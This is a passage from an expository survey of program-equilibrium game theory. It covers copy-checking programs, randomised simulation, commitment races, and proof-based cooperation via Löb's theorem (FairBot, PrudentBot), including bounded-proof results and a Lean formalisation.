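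Suppose Bob adds a comment to his program, such as "written by Bob". The comment doesn't change how the program runs, but the texts no longer match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. A renamed variable or an extra blank line would have the same effect. The program passes the tests of consistency, cost and safety, but it fails the test of breadth because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

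Human institutions can treat two players as copies even when they aren't identical. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes a divorcing couple whose dispute is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can go without a lawyer, hire a tough one, who is always aggressive, or hire a flexible one, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and is aggressive towards everybody else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do so, they cooperate. This works because lawyers know each other's types. Two flexible lawyers can differ in other ways, but somebody has to certify that both are flexible.

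### What readable rules can support

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem for program games. In Cooper and colleagues' restatement, which covers programs restricted so that they always halt, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium exactly when the players could produce it by randomising independently and each gets at least what they can secure alone. The proof extends the copy-checking idea. Each program plays its part in the intended outcome if the texts match, and otherwise limits the other player to what they can secure alone.

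In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the theorem allows mutual cooperation, but also mutual defection and many unequal outcomes. For example, Alice could always cooperate while Bob cooperates three-quarters of the time, which gives her 1.5 and him 2.25. In Hi-Lo, both players could get the same payoff, anywhere from 2/3 to 2.

Kalai and colleagues extend the range of outcomes by letting players randomise jointly. In one of their games, two players each choose to fight or relinquish. If both fight, each gets 2, and if both relinquish, each gets 0. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets 0. Two players who randomise independently can each expect at most 3 1/8, by fighting with probability 5/8. If they could toss a coin to decide which of them relinquishes, each would expect 5.

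The players can toss the coin themselves, without a trusted third party. Each submits a sealed number, 1 or 2, with a contract under which the first player wins if the numbers match and the second wins if they differ. A player who picks 1 or 2 with equal probability makes the result fair, whatever the other does. The general proof uses the same method with numbers between 0 and 1. Each player names a joint plan, a number and a fallback action. If both name the same plan, the two numbers together determine which of its outcomes occurs. If they name different plans, each plays their fallback, chosen to limit the other's payoff. Kalai and colleagues use this to show that two players can reach any payoffs that are possible with joint randomisation and give each at least what they can secure. In their model, players may also decline to commit and play the original game.

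Joint lotteries matter less in the three games here, because in each one a single pair of actions is the best outcome that treats the players equally. The greater difficulty is that there are too many equilibria. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine this happening without communication, but fairly likely if the parties can talk. Players who submit copy-checking programs have the same problem. They have replaced the Prisoner's Dilemma with a matching game like Hi-Lo, but with an enormous number of options and no obvious choice among the many texts that would work equally well.

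### Promises that depend on each other

The comment breaks the copy-checker because the program checks the partner's wording, not what the partner does. A player could instead promise to do whatever the partner does. But if Alice and Bob both promise this, mutual cooperation and mutual defection would each keep both promises, and nothing determines which one occurs. If Alice promises to match Bob and he promises to do the opposite of what she does, no outcome keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues give the example of two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices is consistent with both advertisements.

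Howard tried to avoid such circles in 1971 by building a hierarchy in which rules at each level respond only to rules at the level below. Kalai and colleagues have a simpler requirement, that each commitment specify an action for every commitment the other player might make, not for every action that might result. Under this requirement, a newspaper would reject "we will undercut any competitor by $50", because it gives no definite price when the competitor places the same advertisement. The newspaper could accept "we will match any posted price", because the competitor's posted price is part of its advertisement.

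Copy-checking meets this requirement but limits which programs can cooperate. *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure*, which extends the theory to players with private information, points out that commitments conditional on the other player's identity avoid circularity but rule out cooperation with differently built programs that would make the same decisions.

### Simulation that stops at random

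The program in *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) still commits to matching its partner, but the matching process always terminates. It uses a small fixed probability ε, such as 1/10, and works as follows.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the partner.
2. Otherwise, run the partner's program and give it this program's text as its input.
3. Do whatever the partner's program did in that run.

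If Alice and Bob both submit this program, her program may run his, which may run hers, and so on. At each level, the program cooperates immediately with probability ε, which ends the nesting. Let *L* be the average number of levels, counting Alice's real program as the first. The first level always runs, and with probability 1 − ε it starts a simulation, which also averages *L* levels. So *L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*, which gives *L* = 1/ε. When ε is 1/10, the average is ten levels, and only about 0.5% of games have more than 50. The program at the deepest level cooperates, and each program above it copies the one below. The real programs therefore always cooperate, even when ε is only 1/10.

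The earlier proof that two exact simulators never finish does not apply here, because the simulated Bob draws its own random numbers and may stop much sooner than the real one. Alice's program simulates one run of Bob's program, which is enough to predict Bob's program perfectly if it always does the same thing.

To check that the pair is an equilibrium, suppose Alice submits this program and Bob submits one that cooperates with probability *q* when it faces hers. His program gets the same input in the simulation as in the real game, so it can't behave well only when Alice's program is watching. Alice's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*. Bob's expected payoff is then

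1 + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*q*] − *q* = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)*q*.

If ε is less than 1/2, Bob's payoff increases with *q*, so he does best by always cooperating, which earns him 2. When ε is 1/10, for example, always defecting would earn him only 1.2. If ε is exactly 1/2, he gets 2 whatever he does. If ε is greater than 1/2, he does best by defecting. So the pair is an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/2.

Alice's program sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, but her expected payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma is never more than ε below the 1 she could secure by defecting. She can reduce this loss by choosing a smaller ε, which makes the simulation longer. With ε at 1/100, her expected loss is at most 0.01, and a game against a copy takes 100 levels on average. A player with a strict time limit could also defect if the simulation took too long. With ε at 1/10 and a limit of 100 levels, a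 program facing its copy would reach the limit in about one game in 38,000. A partner who deliberately wasted time would reach it much more often, but would only bring about mutual defection.

Two versions of the program cooperate even if they differ in a comment or in their value of ε, because every chain of simulations still ends in cooperation. Oesterheld compares the program to tit-for-tat in the repeated game, where the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round. He also shows how to turn other strategies for repeated two-player games into programs for games played once. Cooper and colleagues add that simulation works on programs too complicated for anyone to interpret, such as large neural networks. That is an advantage over FairBot, which has to prove that its partner will cooperate and is the subject of the next section.

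In the stag hunt, a version that hunts stag with probability ε and otherwise copies the partner also reaches the good outcome against itself. A player would otherwise need 75% confidence that the partner will hunt stag, but this program checks the partner directly. A single check can mislead, however. If ε is tiny and Bob's program hunts stag with probability 3/8, Alice's program also hunts stag with probability of about 3/8, but independently of Bob's choice. She often hunts stag alone, and her expected payoff is about 2.44 instead of the 3 she could have secured. Bob loses as much as she does, so the danger comes more from a careless or malicious partner than from a selfish one.

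In Hi-Lo, the players still have to choose which action their programs take when they don't simulate each other. If both choose Hi and otherwise copy each other, they always play Hi. If Alice's program uses Hi and Bob's uses Lo, with ε at 1/10, their simulations may end on different actions. Each player then expects only about 0.75, which is better than the 0 they got from copying with equal time limits and mismatched defaults, but far below the 2 they would get if both played Hi. If both programs use Lo, they always play Lo, though this is not an equilibrium. If Bob switched to a program that always plays Hi, Alice's would copy it nine times out of ten, and he would expect 1.8 instead of 1. Copying can therefore let one player lead the other out of a bad match. This doesn't work if both players submit programs that play Lo unconditionally, which is still an equilibrium.

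### More players and shared randomness

With three players, each simulation that doesn't stop immediately runs two other programs, so a simulation leads to 2 − 2ε new ones on average. This is more than one whenever ε is below 1/2, so the total can grow forever. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program decide at the start how deep its simulations will go.

In this method, all programs receive the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on copies of the list with one or more numbers removed from the front. This gives the simulated programs lower counts, so the process must end. The program then looks at what every program did at each lower count and follows a policy such as "cooperate unless a program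 has defected".

A naive implementation of this repeats the same simulations so many times that the expected running time is infinite when ε is small. But there are only as many distinct simulations at each count as there are players, so programs can store and reuse the results. The expected time is then finite and grows only as a polynomial in 1/ε, provided that the policies are quick to carry out.

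With a shared list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for any number of players. The programs can support any payoffs that are possible with joint randomisation, as long as every player gets strictly more than they can secure. A player might try to escape punishment by submitting a program whose choice depends on private random numbers, but the other programs can detect in simulation that it has consulted those numbers, and they punish it for doing so.

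Without a shared list, simulation can't support every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all of them cooperate, they get 10 each. If the first pirate defects, he gets 14 unless both of the others hire lawyers, in which case everyone gets 9. Suppose his program defects with probability 3/4 and arranges its randomness so that all the simulations run by any one partner show the same choice. Each partner then detects the defection with probability at most 3/4. Because they detect it independently, one may hire a lawyer when the other doesn't. The first pirate gets more than 10.6 on average even when the others respond in the way that hurts him most, so cooperation is not an equilibrium.

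Cooper and colleagues extend this to all programs that use the others only by running them, subject to a mild condition on halting. Without shared randomness, no such programs can make full cooperation between the pirates an equilibrium. Copy-checkers can, because all three would detect a changed text. Simulation treats programs that act alike the same way, so it rules out good outcomes in some games.

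The Prisoner's Dilemma used here isn't one of those games. Its payoff formula, 1 + 2*y* − *x*, is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for games of this form even without shared randomness. The theorem doesn't apply to Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, whose formulas contain products of *x* and *y*, but in those games the good outcome is already an equilibrium of the original game.

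A player can sometimes make up for the lack of shared randomness by simulating more than once. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, Alice can keep $3 or send it to Bob. If she sends it, it doubles to $6, and Bob can keep it all or return $4. Suppose Bob's program returns the $4 with probability *f*, and Alice's program runs it once and sends the money only if the simulated Bob returned the $4. Bob's expected payoff is *f*(6 − 4*f*), which is greatest at *f* = 3/4, where he gets $2.25 on average, compared with $2 if he always returned the $4. If Alice's program runs his twice and sends the money only if the simulated Bob returned the $4 both times, his expected payoff is *f*²(6 − 4*f*), which is greatest at *f* = 1, so he does best by always returning the $4.

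### Watching the same simulation

When Kovarik and colleagues' machine ran a single joint simulation, mutual defection was the only outcome, because agents that saw the simulation knew they were in the real game. In the recursive version, the simulated agents have the same machine, and so do the agents in their simulations. To keep this from going on forever, the machine has a small chance, say 1%, of failing to start each simulation. When it fails, the agents using it have to act at once. Agents at all higher levels see everything that happened below them before they act, but they can't tell whether they are real or simulated.

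Suppose both agents follow the rule "cooperate unless a simulation has shown a defection". An agent about to act should assign only a 1% probability to being real. If it defects and is real, it gets 3. If it defects in a simulation, the agents above it see this and defect too, so the real agents get 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, while cooperating is worth 2. With the payoffs used here, the rule is an equilibrium if the machine refuses with probability at most 1/2. The threshold is the same as for Oesterheld's ε because the gains and losses are the same.

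Kovarik and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds count for less. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last, and the agents never know which round is the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies to the arrangement too. Cooper and colleagues describe their programs with shared randomness as a way to get the effect of joint simulation without a central machine.

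Under this equivalence, the weaknesses of repeated games also carry over. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one player can extort the other by threatening permanent defection. Kovarik and colleagues give the example of an agent that demands the right to defect against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations below them is divisible by ten.

Agents with a fixed budget have a more serious problem. Suppose everyone knows that the machine runs exactly 100 nested simulations. Agents who have seen 100 know that they are real, so they defect. Agents who have seen 99 know that agents who see one more will defect whatever happens, so they defect too, and so on down to the first simulation. Kovarik and colleagues show that this case is equivalent to a game repeated a fixed number of times, so in the Prisoner's Dilemma both players always defect. A bounded agent that uses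 joint simulation therefore has to keep the stopping point uncertain.

### When the partner can see only part of the rule

All these results assume that other players can read a player's program, or at least run it exactly as it will run in the real game. Often they can do neither. Suppose Alice can read only the first page of Bob's program. Bob can fill that page with an ordinary cooperative program and add an instruction on the second page that makes the program defect.

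Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study such cases by giving each program a belief about the partner's program, expressed as a probability distribution, instead of the text of that program. The belief depends on which program the partner submitted, but several programs may produce the same belief. A player has undetectable deviations if, for any program they might submit, any belief it might receive and any action, they could instead submit another program that takes that action on receiving that belief and gives the partner the same belief as the original program.

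Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations and choose their programs without randomising, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game, in which each player picks a definite action. Suppose Alice and Bob cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Bob can substitute a program that defects but looks the same to Alice's program. Her program receives the same belief and still cooperates, so he gets 3 instead of 2. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium outcome. In Hi-Lo, both players choosing Hi and both choosing Lo are equilibrium outcomes, as are both hunting stag and both hunting hare in the stag hunt. Hiding the programs therefore prevents cooperation where players have an incentive to cheat, but it doesn't change the problem of selecting among several equilibria.

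Economists had debated the same issue about people who hire agents to act for them. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that secretly hiring an agent could not really change a game's equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could, under a stricter definition of equilibrium.

Testing a program without reading it may not be enough either. Duclaux and colleagues point out that if Alice's program only observes how Bob's program behaves on a set of test inputs, Bob can write his program to behave differently on all other inputs. Testing deters him from doing this only if his program can't distinguish the tests from the real game. Oesterheld's program and the recursive machine also depend on this condition.

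The theorem covers only players whose deviations are completely undetectable, but partial detection can be enough to remove the incentive to defect. Suppose Alice's program normally cooperates, but detects a defecting program with probability *d* and defects in response. It never mistakes a cooperating program for a defecting one. If Bob defects, his expected payoff is 1 + 2(1 − *d*) = 3 − 2*d*, which is no more than the 2 he gets by cooperating if *d* is at least 1/2.

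In *Parametric Open Source Games*, Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026) also let the strength of the connection between players vary. Each player chooses a number θ instead of a program. Alice's probability of cooperating is σ(θ_A + γθ_B) and Bob's is σ(θ_B + γθ_A), where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The coupling γ measures how strongly each player's behaviour responds to the other's number, with no response when γ is 0.

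The players learn by gradient ascent, repeatedly making small changes to their numbers in whichever direction raises their own payoff. Suppose both numbers start near 0, so each player cooperates about half the time. A small increase in θ_A raises Bob's probability of cooperating by γ times as much as it raises Alice's. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used here, each unit increase in Alice's probability of cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 directly and raises it by 2γ through Bob's increased cooperation. She therefore moves towards cooperation if γ is greater than 0.5 and towards defection if it is less.

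For other symmetric games with two actions, Todorov and colleagues give the threshold as (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*)/(*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*), provided the denominator is positive. Here *R* is the payoff when both players cooperate and *P* the payoff when neither does. When only one cooperates, that player gets *S* and the other gets *T*. They say that players in a stag hunt need no coupling, which is true for their payoffs. But with the payoffs here the threshold is again 0.5, because a partner who hunts stag half the time falls short of the 75% needed to make stag the better choice. In Hi-Lo the threshold is −1, so the players move towards Hi without any coupling.

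The threshold concerns only the direction in which players start to move, not whether they end up in an equilibrium. With Todorov and colleagues' payoffs, the threshold is 3/7, yet when γ is 0.7 a player can still gain by moving away from the most cooperative pair of numbers. The same is true here. Suppose numbers must lie between −5 and 5, γ is 0.7, and Bob has chosen 5. If Alice also chooses 5, both almost always cooperate and she gets about 2. If she chooses −4.5, she cooperates only 27% of the time, but Bob still cooperates 86% of the time and her expected payoff is about 2.46. Bob's chance of cooperating levels off near 100%, so Alice can cooperate much less before his chance falls much.

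Todorov and colleagues also had the players learn the coupling themselves, using small neural networks. Players that started with strong coupling reached high payoffs, but those that started with none did not reliably find it. Learning in small steps often failed to reach cooperation even though it was possible for these players, so someone may have to supply the coupling in advance.

### Racing to commit first

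Kalai and colleagues trace the observation that commitment can benefit the player who makes it to Thomas Schelling's work of 1956 and 1960. If a commitment can change what the other player does, each player may want to commit first, and the resulting competition is called a commitment race. Program games exclude this race because they are defined so that everyone submits at the same time.

In Hi-Lo and the stag hunt, a race to commit first does no harm, because the first player to commit settles which equilibrium both play. If Bob visibly commits to Hi or to stag, Alice's best response is to do the same, and both get the best payoff in the game.

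In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who commits first can demand more than an equal share. Suppose Bob commits to a program that cooperates 60% of the time if Alice's program always cooperates, and otherwise defects. If Alice reads it before writing her own, she will choose to always cooperate, because that gets her 1.2 and anything else gets her at most 1. Bob then gets 2.4. But if both players rush to submit such programs, neither program meets the other's demand, so both defect and each player gets 1.

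Alice can protect herself by committing to Oesterheld's program before Bob makes his demand. By the earlier calculation, no program can then earn Bob more than 2, which he gets by always cooperating. She doesn't need to know anything about him first, so she loses nothing by committing early. If Bob also rushes to commit and chooses the same kind of program, the two cooperate, so rushing is dangerous in this game mainly when players rush to make demands.

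This defence fails if Bob has already committed. His program defects because Alice's does not always cooperate, and she gets slightly less than 1 when she could have had 1.2. A policy of refusing helps her only if Bob expects it before he commits. This is a particular difficulty for bounded agents, because Bob can commit while Alice is still studying him. A player who thinks less may commit first, and if both players cut their thinking short for this reason, they will commit while knowing very little about each other.

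Copying also doesn't help when the players need to do different things. In a game that Kalai and colleagues use to represent a custody dispute, each parent can insist or yield. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise both get 0. The first parent to commit to insisting gets 3, but if both commit at the same moment, both get 0. A contract that chooses who insists by a fair lottery would give each an expected 2.5, which is more than either gets by yielding. But both parents would have to sign it before either committed to insisting, and a parent who expects to commit first would prefer the 3.

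## Cooperation based on proof instead of simulation

Oesterheld's program avoids the regress by ending its simulations at random. A program can also avoid it by proving what its partner's program will do without running it. FairBot reads the partner's program and searches for a proof that the partner will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

FairBot easily finds a proof that a program that always cooperates will cooperate, so it cooperates too. If its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true, FairBot finds no such proof for a program that always defects. Soundness also makes FairBot unexploitable, because it cooperates only when it has proved that its partner will too.

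Barasz and colleagues show that two FairBots always cooperate, a result they credit to Vladimir Slepnev. This outcome is not obvious, because Alice's FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that Bob's will, and Bob's cooperates only if it finds a proof that Alice's will. Each proof seems to need the other one first, which would make both searches fail and both programs defect. But mutual cooperation looks consistent too, because if both proofs exist, both programs find them and both proofs are correct.

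### Löb's theorem

The result depends on a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The theorem applies to any proof system that includes Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so sentences of arithmetic can describe both. For any sentence φ, let □φ be the sentence "φ has a proof in this system", and let → mean "if … then".

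If a system is sound, □φ → φ is true for every φ, so one might expect the system to prove it for every φ. Löb's theorem shows that this happens only when the system can prove φ anyway:

If a system proves □φ → φ, then it proves φ.

The usual proof starts with a self-referential sentence ψ, constructed to be equivalent to □ψ → φ, which means "if this sentence has a proof, then φ is true". The proof then takes six steps.

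1. Suppose ψ has a proof. Then the equivalent sentence □ψ → φ also has a proof.
2. A system that includes Peano Arithmetic can check its own proofs. So if ψ has a proof, □ψ has one as well.
3. Combining these two proofs gives a proof of φ. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, the system proves □φ → φ. It therefore proves □ψ → φ.
5. That sentence is equivalent to ψ, so the system has proved ψ.
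6. Since ψ has a proof, the system also proves □ψ. Together with step 4, this proves φ.

### Why two FairBots cooperate

Let A be the sentence "Alice's FairBot cooperates with Bob's", and let B be "Bob's FairBot cooperates with Alice's". Alice's program cooperates if there is a proof of B, and Bob's cooperates if there is a proof of A. Both facts follow directly from the programs' code, so the system proves □B → A and □A → B. Barasz and colleagues build on these two implications.

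1. If A and B both have proofs, then both are true: (□A and □B) → (A and B).
2. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of each: □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
3. Putting these together gives □(A and B) → (A and B).
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves "A and B".

Both programs find this proof and cooperate. The proof has a finite length and doesn't involve running either program, so there is no regress.

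The same argument does not work for mutual defection, because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but defects whenever it fails to find one. Critch, Dennis and Russell describe a program called CupodBot, for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which searches for a proof that its partner will defect and cooperates if it finds none. If A and B are sentences about defecting, the four steps above show that two CupodBots defect against each other. They get 1 each, while two FairBots get 2 each, even though CupodBot sounds like the more trusting program.

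The argument holds even if the two programs have different text. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, by LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, compares this with the early copy-checking programs. Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a mathematical formula, so the two would have defected against each other, but FairBots written in those two ways would cooperate.

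### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, which earns it 2 when it could safely have defected and earned 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a waste, and they use an example to answer the objection that FairBot is right to treat a trusting partner well. A person with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make the person much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. The payoffs can be those of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody would reciprocate by infecting their friends. If the person cared about the virus, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma.

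They therefore propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if two proofs exist:

- a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the partner cooperates with PrudentBot;
- a proof that the partner defects against a program that always defects. This proof may also use the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

A program that always cooperates fails the second check, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3. FairBot and another PrudentBot each pass both checks. In those pairings each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does, so by Löb's theorem they again both cooperate.

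The second check needs the extra axiom because it often requires a proof that a search fails. For example, FairBot defects against a constant defector because it finds no proof that the defector cooperates. Peano Arithmetic proves that the defector defects, so it could also prove that the defector cooperates only if it were inconsistent. Proving that FairBot's search fails therefore requires the consistency of Peano Arithmetic, which Peano Arithmetic can't prove, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Without the extra axiom, PrudentBot would not cooperate with itself.

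PrudentBot also has to test its partner against a third program, because proofs about how the partner treats PrudentBot itself would not distinguish FairBot from a constant cooperator. If a program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates in return. A program that considers only what it can prove about how its partner treats it would then have the same evidence about both partners, so it would have to treat them alike.

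When programs' actions depend only on what they can prove about their partners' actions, we can calculate the outcome without searching for proofs. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a program that does this in stages. At each stage, a statement counts as provable if it was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every statement counts as provable there, including false ones. The actions eventually stop changing, and those final actions are the ones the programs take.

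| Stage | FairBot against FairBot | FairBot against a constant defector | PrudentBot against a constant cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| 1 | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| 2 and later | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

PrudentBot takes one stage longer to settle because its second check assumes that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. At stage 0, even contradictions count as provable, so that assumption is false and the check passes whatever the partner does.

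A program that exploits constant cooperators can lose the cooperation of programs that check for this. Duclaux and colleagues include one such checker, TitForTatBot, which runs its partner against a constant cooperator and copies the partner's move. It cooperates with FairBot, but it and PrudentBot defect against each other. So whether PrudentBot does better than FairBot depends on which partners are common. No program does best against every partner, since somebody can always write a program that punishes it. Barasz and colleagues give the example of TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector, and so defects against both FairBot and PrudentBot.

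### Proofs of limited length

The programs described so far can search through proofs of any length, which a bounded agent can't do. A bounded FairBot searches only proofs of up to *k* symbols. Barasz and colleagues wrote that all their theorems would hold for bounded programs with the right parameters, because logicians already had versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. They left it to the reader to construct such programs.

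For FairBot, Andrew Critch proved the claim with a theorem that he circulated in 2016 and published in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (2019). Let □ₖφ mean "φ has a proof of at most *k* symbols", and let φ[*k*] be a statement about the number *k*. In the form that Duclaux and colleagues use, the theorem is:

Suppose the system proves that □ₖφ[*k*] → φ[*k*] for every *k* above some number. Then, for every sufficiently large *k*, φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols.

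To apply the theorem to FairBot, let φ[*k*] be "a FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy". If φ[*k*] has a proof of at most *k* symbols, both programs find it and cooperate, so φ[*k*] is true. The theorem's condition therefore holds, and two FairBots with a large enough limit cooperate.

The proof follows the six steps of the proof of Löb's theorem while counting symbols. Its self-referential sentence concerns proofs much shorter than *k*, with lengths comparable to a power of log *k*. One general argument covers every *k*, so its length does not depend on *k*. Applying it to a particular *k* adds roughly as many symbols as *k* has digits, a number that grows like log *k*.

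Step 2 takes the most symbols, because the system has to prove that a proof of a certain length exists. Critch assumed that this takes a number of symbols proportional to that length. Duclaux and colleagues prove a weaker bound for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is still enough, because any fixed power of log *k* is eventually smaller than *k*.

Critch's paper also has a theorem about programs that are not copies of each other. He calls a program fair if it provably cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its partner cooperates with it. "Short enough" means at most *k* symbols plus an allowance that grows with the length of the partner's code, because a proof about a program has to describe the program. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other once their proof-length limits are large enough. FairBot is fair if its proof search has this allowance,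 and a constant cooperator is fair because it always cooperates. PrudentBot is not fair, because it defects against a constant cooperator, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

The theorem shows that a threshold for "sufficiently large" *k* exists but does not give its value. The degree-16 bound suggests how large a guaranteed threshold might be. Even if the proof in step 2 were only log₂ *k* symbols long, the 16th power of that length would not fall below *k* until *k* passed about 2^109, or 6 × 10^32. The true threshold may be far lower, since the bound is only an upper limit. But searching for a proof takes a lot of computation even when *k* is small. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are more than 10^130 strings of 100 symbols, and a program that tried them one by one would never finish in practice.

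### Answers for one proof system

Critch, Dennis and Russell worked with an unspecified proof system that satisfies several assumptions about proof length, and they left a list of open problems. Duclaux and colleagues answer some of those problems for a specific system, S. S adds to Peano Arithmetic a symbol for cooperating, a symbol for defecting, and an axiom that one of these symbols stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it.

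One open problem was what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot with the same limit *k*. FairBot searches for a proof of "CupodBot cooperates with FairBot", and CupodBot searches for a proof of "FairBot defects against CupodBot". CupodBot's code is FairBot's code with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, including in the statement it tries to prove, so the same swap turns each statement into the other.

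Because S treats the two action symbols symmetrically, swapping them in any valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The two searches therefore either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CupodBot would defect. But FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so both searches fail. FairBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0. This is true for every *k*, not just large ones.

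The staged calculation gives the same result for the unbounded programs. In the bounded case, the answer depends on exact proof lengths, and Duclaux and colleagues claim it only for S. In a system where "cooperate" is always 1 and "defect" is always 0, the swapped proof might be slightly longer or invalid, so the original problem remains open for such systems.

They also correct an example in the 2022 paper, a program called DIMCID that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner defects". DIMCID defects against everybody when *k* is large enough, although Critch, Dennis and Russell wrote that it would cooperate with a constant cooperator. Suppose there is a proof that DIMCID defects. Then "if I cooperate, my partner defects" also has a proof, because an "if X then Y" statement is true whenever X is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects. So if "DIMCID defects" has a proof, it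 is true, and by Löb's theorem it does have a proof. The argument doesn't depend on what the partner does. The result also settles another of the open problems, since FairBot must defect against a program that always defects.

The correction relies on the bounded Löb theorem, not on the symmetry of S, so it should carry over to other systems where that theorem holds. A similar program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". It doesn't have DIMCID's defect, because acting on the proof makes the "if" part true. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself and with FairBot.

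Duclaux and colleagues wrote their results in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proof. Language models wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, but this does not make the proofs less reliable, because the kernel checks them all the same. About 96,000 lines prove the bound on step 2. With this bound, Duclaux and colleagues can establish the bounded Löb theorem for S without Critch's assumptions about proof length. A reader still has to trust a library of mathematical logic and check that ten basic definitions, such as those of proof length and of what a program plays, mean what they should.

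### Proving that a search failed

Nobody has worked out the outcome of nine of the 78 pairings among the twelve programs in the main library, and Lean cannot help with these. In each of them, a program's action depends on whether it can prove, within its limit, that some other search fails.

Such a proof can be longer than the search allows. For example, a program called AntiBot searches for a proof of at most *k* symbols that it will defect, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. A sound system can't contain such a proof, because AntiBot would find it and cooperate, making the proven statement false. AntiBot therefore defects, but any proof that it does must be longer than *k* symbols. Such a proof exists, since one can check every candidate of at most *k* symbols in turn, but it may be far too long for a program with limit *k* to find.

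The undecided cases involve the statement "no proof of up to *n* symbols leads to a contradiction". S can prove this for any particular *n*, but nobody knows whether it can do so in about *n* symbols. If a program in one of these pairings could find the proof it needs, a proof that short would exist.

Bounded PrudentBot depends on the same question. The unbounded version uses an extra axiom to prove that FairBot's search fails against a constant defector. Duclaux and colleagues' bounded version has no stronger system, so it must find this proof within *k* symbols. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself if it can, and otherwise both pairings end in mutual defection. Whether a bounded PrudentBot exists was another of the open problems, but its existence doesn't yet show that it keeps PrudentBot's main advantage.

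Another of the problems, CupodBot against CIMCIC, remains open. The same three outcomes are still possible, but Duclaux and colleagues have shown which questions about proof length determine the outcome.

### Cost and opaque partners

Bounded FairBot satisfies the consistency and safety tests. Any proof it acts on is correct, and its partner can never defect while it cooperates. Two FairBots are also in equilibrium. Bob could get more than 2 only by switching to a program that defects while Alice's program cooperates, which is impossible against FairBot.

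The proof-based approach does much worse on the amount of computation it needs. The proof search always ends, but Duclaux and colleagues call it computationally impractical, and they determine each outcome by proving what the programs do instead of running them. LaVictoire and colleagues likewise accept that bounded versions may need intractably long computations, and say their theorems show that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical. The staged calculation is fast, but it applies to unbounded programs whose behaviour somebody has already written as a formula about provability.

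FairBot also defects against cooperative partners if it can't prove that they will cooperate. Suppose Bob's program checks a billion cases of some numerical pattern and cooperates if it finds no exception. If the pattern holds but has no short explanation, the program always cooperates, yet the only proof may be a record of the whole calculation. Nobody has a method for proving how a large neural network will behave in a game like this. Duclaux and colleagues describe the gap between their small programs and such networks as a main obstacle to applying the theory.

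In the researchers' experiments with programs that receive only a belief about the partner, each program adds up the probabilities of the possible partners it would cooperate with, and cooperates if the total is at least a set caution level. They measure transparency by how much of the uncertainty about the partner's identity the belief removes. In one experiment, programs with similar behaviour were the hardest to tell apart. With a caution level of 80%, a fully cooperative equilibrium existed at 48% transparency but not at 47%. At 48%, every simulated population reached it.

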